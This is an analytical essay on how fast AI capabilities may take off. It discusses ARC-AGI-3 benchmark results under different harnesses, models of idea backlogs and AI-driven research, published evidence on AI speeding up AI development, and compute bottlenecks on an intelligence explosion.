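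A broad index rises steadily because it combines tests of many difficulties, and scores on harder tests begin to rise as scores on easier ones reach their ceiling. ARC-AGI-3 is near the opposite extreme. Its designers chose puzzles that people could solve and existing AI systems couldn't, so scores had to start near zero and any rise from there had to be steep.

The games themselves probably add to the effect. The score depends on how many moves a player makes compared with people, so a model that solves a level with many wasted moves gets little credit. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the organisers had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even when they succeeded. Instead, the results were closer to all or nothing. Once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

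Running the same formula backwards gives an estimate of how much ability had to rise to produce each new score: about 3.0 units from GPT-5.5 to Sol, 1.6 from Sol to Opus 5, and 1.4 from Opus 5 to Astra. By this estimate, the largest advance was the first, when the score rose from almost nothing to 7.8 per cent, and the smallest was the last, the 32-point gain that got the headlines. These estimates are rough, because an efficiency score isn't quite a probability of success. The index also doesn't fully explain the scores. Opus 5 is only half a point above Sol on it, so Opus 5 must be particularly good at this sort of puzzle.

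AI Impacts' measure gives very different results here depending on which period is used as the trend. The record rose by about 30 points in the three months between GPT-5.5 and Opus 5. If that was the trend, Astra was about two months ahead of it. Measured against the flat stretch from March to April, any visible improvement would equal centuries of progress.

The broad index is the better guide to takeoff as a whole, because a system that could transform the economy would need many abilities at once. But an average can hide an important jump in a single ability. If a model suddenly became able to break into well-defended computer networks, an index of 40 tests might barely move, even if the score on one of them rose sharply.

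The leading companies have also stayed close together, which one wouldn't expect if one of them had found an idea worth years of progress. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that in late November 2026 the top models were all tied at 62 on Artificial Analysis's index, unless one ran Anthropic's at its most expensive setting. (The company had revised its index by then, so this isn't comparable with Astra's 61 in September.)

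### One model, two scores

On the day of Astra's release, ARC Prize published a second score for it, 99.9 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* used this score to support its statement that the model "saturates" the test. Both scores came from the same model, run with different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what it can remember between steps.

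ARC Prize's Standard harness treats every company's models alike. A model sees the game, makes a move and chooses what to write in its notes, but it can't keep the private reasoning behind the move. ARC Prize's second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the private reasoning and replaces the older parts of a game's record with a summary when the record gets too long.

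OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the effect in July. The company's engineers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could finish a Pokémon game but scored only 7.8 per cent on simple puzzles. They found that Sol had to work out each game afresh after every move, and that the harness dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When they kept Sol's reasoning between moves and summarised the history, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

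Memory affected Astra's performance more than reasoning did. It scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off, far more than in the Standard harness with reasoning at maximum. In games it solved under both conditions, it used about half as much text with the adapter and finished in less than a third of the time.

This is a less pure case of overhang than it first appears. A change of settings released a large amount of ability that the model already had, but for the most part that ability had been missing only from the test. OpenAI already knew how to use it. The company trains its models to keep their reasoning, and it had both settings turned on in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. Any customer could turn them on. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* says that rival developers can't use the adapter, which is true of their own models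 but doesn't mean that the ability was unused.

The two scores mostly measure different things. ARC Prize thinks that a truly general system should be able to decide for itself what to write down, and that a common harness is the only fair way to compare companies. The Provider Adapter shows what customers can get from the model. The jump from Sol's 7.8 per cent to Astra's 99.9 comes partly from the change of harness. TNW admits that it compared these two figures in its coverage of the launch.

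Even the fair comparison, of 7.8 with 62.7, may partly reflect a narrow skill at taking notes. ARC Prize noticed that Astra's notes were unusually compact and precise, and that it invented a kind of algebraic shorthand for each game. In a harness that erases everything except the notes, a model that takes better notes will score much better even if it is only slightly better at puzzles.

Claude Opus 5 is a more plausible case of unused potential. It scored 30.2 per cent in the Standard harness in July. By September, Nvidia had built a harness in which it cleared every level. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* then claimed nearly the same result with ordinary programming tools. The harness logged each game in a file, which the model searched when necessary, and the model wrote 734 small programs over 25 games to test its ideas. This is a vendor's claim about its own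 product, and a model that can write and run programs is doing an easier task than one that can't. But Opus 5 already had the potential, and it went unused until people found out how to get this performance from the model, which took them less than two months.

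## What happens when AI systems do the searching?

In the models so far, each searcher has a fixed level of competence. But AI companies already use AI systems to look for better ways to build AI, and those systems improve every few months. A field that becomes good at finding ideas after decades of overlooking them may progress quite differently from one that was always good or always bad at it.

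### A backlog that drains

The following model is another invented illustration, with many small ideas instead of a single large one. Suppose ideas become usable at a rate of *r* per year, as hardware improves and earlier discoveries make new ones possible. Researchers find each usable idea at a rate of λ per year, and every idea is worth the same small amount. If there are *B* ideas in the backlog, then

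yearly change in the backlog = *r* − λ*B*

The backlog grows until researchers find ideas as fast as new ones become usable, which happens when *B* = *r*/λ. If *r* is 2 and λ is 0.1, the backlog settles at 20 ideas, and each idea goes unfound for ten years on average. If λ is 1 instead, it settles at 2 ideas, and the average falls to one year.

Both fields make two discoveries a year in the long run, because nobody can keep finding ideas faster than they become usable. So both progress smoothly, with the worse field nine years behind.

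Now suppose that AI systems take over the search in the worse field, and λ rises at once from 0.1 to 1. Discoveries leap from 2 a year to 20, then fall back towards 2 as the backlog drains:

| Year | Discoveries | Ideas left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2 | 20 |
| First year after | 13.4 | 8.6 |
| Second | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| Third | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Fourth | 2.6 | 2.3 |

The field eventually makes 18 extra discoveries, or nine years' worth. In general,

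size of the burst in years of earlier progress = old average wait − new average wait

The burst is bigger if the searcher was worse before the change. Improving an already good searcher adds little. If λ rose another tenfold, from 1 to 10, the extra burst would equal less than a year of progress.

If λ instead rises from 0.1 to 1 over twenty years, by the same percentage each year, the field makes nearly as many extra discoveries but never more than about 3.4 in a year. Progress is therefore abrupt when competence stays low for a long time and then rises sharply. Steady competence, whether high or low, gives smooth progress as long as the ideas are small.

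The model leaves out two possibilities that matter for AI. Discoveries may make further ideas usable, which would raise *r* and keep progress fast after the backlog is used up. AI systems may also be able to find only some of the ideas, and if they can find half, the burst shrinks to four and a half years.

### Davidson and Byrnes

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, expects competence to rise fast but without a sudden break. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), he estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, his answer is about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. AI takes over research tasks a few at a time,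 which speeds up work on the next system. In the backlog model, λ rises over several years, so the burst is spread out but still very fast by ordinary standards.

The main weakness of this forecast is that Davidson assumes much of its smoothness. His framework, described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, has AI capabilities increase continuously with training compute and with work on algorithms. Such a model can produce a very steep curve, but it can't represent an algorithm that makes a company's existing chips far more useful overnight. Davidson could answer that AI's record since 2012 mostly fits his assumption, because even reasoning training was worth only a couple of years of progress on a broad index.

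Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, doubts that this record is relevant. In his essay *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argues that today's language models won't lead to superhuman AI. He expects it to come from a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the brain's, which nobody has found yet. He thinks that by the time somebody finds it, there will be far more hardware than it needs, and that getting from the first impressive version to one far beyond human ability would take little further research. This is close to Ngo's overhang, but with one very valuable idea instead of a backlog of small ones.

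Christiano's point about crude versions is probably the strongest objection to Byrnes. Neural networks, transformers and reasoning training were all of limited use at first and took years of further work to reach their full value. For Byrnes to be right, a brain-like algorithm would have to be an exception, and researchers would have to miss its weaker forms even though companies now spend heavily on the search. Byrnes can point to the human brain as proof that such an algorithm exists and runs on very little power. But evolution took a long time to tune the brain, so its existence is weak evidence of how well a first attempt to copy its methods would work.

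AI systems that are good at ordinary research can produce the acceleration Davidson forecasts, but the algorithm Byrnes forecasts may not be found until somebody, human or machine, has an unusual idea. If AI systems become good only at ordinary research, they could help companies build up even more hardware for that algorithm to run on once it is found.

### Anthropic's evidence

Most of the published evidence on how much AI now speeds up AI research comes from companies that sell AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test that the company repeats with each new model. Claude must speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible, while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would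 need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

As Anthropic itself says, the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is, and no real training run would get 52 times faster. In effect, the company gives Claude a task with a large backlog of possible improvements and measures how much of it Claude can clear. Comparing models is more informative, and suggests that λ has risen very quickly for ideas that a computer can check.

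Choosing what to work on is harder to measure. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, and showed Claude only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether Claude or the researcher had proposed the better next step. It favoured Claude's proposal 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. But these moments were all ones where the researcher had chosen badly. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, Claude's suggestion was better only about 20 per cent of the time.

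Anthropic's figures on overall output are higher but harder to interpret. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged in May 2026, and engineers merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated that they could produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. People often overestimate how much AI helps them, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

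None of these figures measures how much faster AI itself is improving. As Anthropic points out, when one part of a process gets faster, the slower parts still limit the overall pace. If coding was not the main thing holding research back, overall progress can speed up much less than coding does.

### Ideas that AI systems can reach

The closest published relative of the backlog model explains why a large gain in speed might lead to only a small gain in progress. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare ideas to apples on a tree. A robot picks apples faster and more cheaply than a person but can't reach the high branches. If *s* is the share of apples within the robot's reach, and *h* and *a* are the amounts of searching that humans and AI agents have done, then

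share of ideas still unfound = *s* exp(−*h* − *a*) + (1 − *s*) exp(−*h*)

If agents can reach 40 per cent of the ideas, they may find those very quickly, but they won't find the other 60 per cent however long they search. More agents of the same kind don't help, since they look for the same ideas. On a loose reading of the evidence from early 2026, the essay estimates that agents can add the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work to a well-studied problem.

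Each new generation of AI would then cause a small burst of progress as it found improvements that the previous generation could not. Cunningham and Shetty still expect total progress to look smooth, because companies release new models often, human discoveries give agents new things to improve, and people use AI to speed up their own work.

The essay gives an example that supports Ngo's view of human researchers. Andrej Karpathy, a leading AI researcher, let an agent work for two days on code he had already tuned by hand for training a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 simple ones that helped. Together they cut the training time by roughly 11 per cent, a small gain. Karpathy said the improvements were real and he had missed them.

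Deeper ideas can produce larger gains. In a public contest to train a small model in the least time, competitors cut the record from 45 minutes to 1.4 in under two years. One idea, a new method for adjusting the network during training, cut the time by 21 per cent, while two improvements that AI systems contributed each cut it by about 1 per cent.

METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, used the same contest to compare costs. It estimated very roughly that each further 1 per cent improvement costs $2,500 in human labour. AI agents were cheaper at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. The agents' curve came from a single run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* also points out that the study leaves out people and AI working together, which is how most research now happens.

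In all these tests, the agent can see from a score whether it has improved. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried questions with no such score. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

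The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In both cases the agent gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. It spent less than half its budget for the model. It also asked other AI systems to review its drafts, and they found many of the faults the authors later criticised. The agent usually added a caveat and carried on with the same approach.

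Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model, and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. But the agents' habits don't depend on the reviewers' opinions, and it is hard to explain the unspent budget by reviewer bias.

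In a contrasting experiment at Anthropic, researchers asked a team of agents to work out how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is an open problem in AI safety, and gave them a way to score their answers. The agents closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two people had closed 23 per cent in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. So AI systems already seem able to search an unfamiliar problem quickly when someone has decided how to measure success. They seem much worse at judging their own progress without a score.

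For now, AI appears to raise λ mainly for ideas that are easy to check. Anthropic argues that this is enough for a large acceleration, because breakthroughs like the transformer come years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That is a fair description of much AI research. But it implies that AI systems will use up the backlog of small improvements faster than before, and they can keep up that speed only if new ones appear as fast as the systems use them.

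### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

Better AI can also lead to AI that is better at research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong this feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or hardware. They multiply three effects together, and progress accelerates by itself if the product is more than 1:

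(effect of research effort on algorithms) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on AI capability) > 1

Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. For the first effect the economists use a value of 1, because they estimate that research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both tripled each year. For the third they use 6.5, with capability defined as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that estimate, doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises the index by about 4.5 points.

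The second effect must then be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. In other words, each extra point on the index must make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If Anthropic's engineers have since become four times as productive, the gain per point is

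4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9 per cent

That is below the threshold. The fourfold gain is self-reported, probably too high, and comes from staff using Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to increase, as it did between earlier generations of models, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The threshold is also very sensitive to the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms have become ten times as efficient each year, as Ho of Epoch AI has guessed, while research effort tripled, the first effect is ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.1. The threshold then drops to roughly 7 per cent per point, which is below the 9 per cent estimate. I wouldn't rely much on either answer until companies publish better data.

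Even a self-sustaining acceleration may not last. Suppose training a model has two stages that cost $1 million each, and AI systems are good at improving only the second. If they make that stage a hundred times cheaper, the total falls from $2 million to $1.01 million. Overall efficiency almost doubles, and then progress slows until somebody improves the first stage. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think such spurts are likely.

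The same can happen with the tasks that make up research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a range of tasks that depend on one another. When some tasks still need a person, making AI cheaper at the others helps less and less, and getting AI to take over the remaining human tasks matters more. Anthropic already has a small version of this problem because Claude now writes code faster than people can review it.

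### Testing ideas takes compute

Compute is probably the most important limit on fast search. Researchers have to test an idea for training AI by training models with and without it, because they can't tell whether it works just by thinking about it. An idea that only helps large systems has to be tested on large systems.

A limit of this kind can make a burst of discoveries much smoother. In the backlog model, suppose λ rises suddenly from 0.1 to 1. Without a limit, the field would jump to 20 discoveries a year. If it has only enough compute to confirm four ideas a year, it makes discoveries at twice its usual rate for eight years, while the backlog shrinks by two a year from 20 to 4. After that, compute is no longer the limit.

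How tight the limit is depends on whether researchers can make up for a lack of compute by thinking harder. They might design better experiments, run smaller ones or discard bad ideas before testing them. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. Suppose compute and labour start out equally important and AI increases the amount of research labour a hundredfold, with no extra compute. Research output would then rise as follows:

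| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in research output |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | about 2-fold |
| 0 | none |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this number from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If the companies responded by buying far more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. This approach gives an estimate of 2.58.

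However, the companies' best models also grew, so a realistic experiment needed much more compute in 2024 than in 2014. In their second model, Whitfill and Wu therefore count near-full-scale experiments instead of raw compute. The price of each of these experiments rose faster than wages, yet companies kept paying for them. This gives an estimate of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

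With an elasticity above 1, AI systems could improve algorithms explosively on a fixed stock of chips, provided that ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. With an elasticity below 1, that could happen only if each advance made further advances so much easier that even a constant number of human researchers would produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

We can't tell from the data which model is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and many of the figures are guesses. The study assumes that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, nine times as much as the final training runs used. A constant error in this ratio wouldn't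 affect the result, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong.

Whether discovering an insight takes much compute is a separate question from whether insights and compute are complements in capability, meaning that an insight is worth more when there is more compute to use it on. An idea might take very little compute to discover and still be most valuable on a huge system. The change would be most abrupt in this case, because fast AI researchers could find the idea at once and a company could immediately use it on all its chips. If the idea can be tested only on a huge system, the need for compute delays its discovery however good the researchers are.

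AI systems that do research need compute to run, and so do their experiments, so a company has to divide its chips between the two. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. It didn't publish the share itself, so we can't tell how much compute this has taken away from experiments.

Scarce compute may also change which ideas researchers look for. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, perhaps partly because researchers who expected ever larger budgets had little reason to look for methods that work well on small ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI systems with a fixed amount of compute might search for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. If many such methods exist, they form a backlog that large companies have had little reason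 to work through, and AI systems could test them with little compute.
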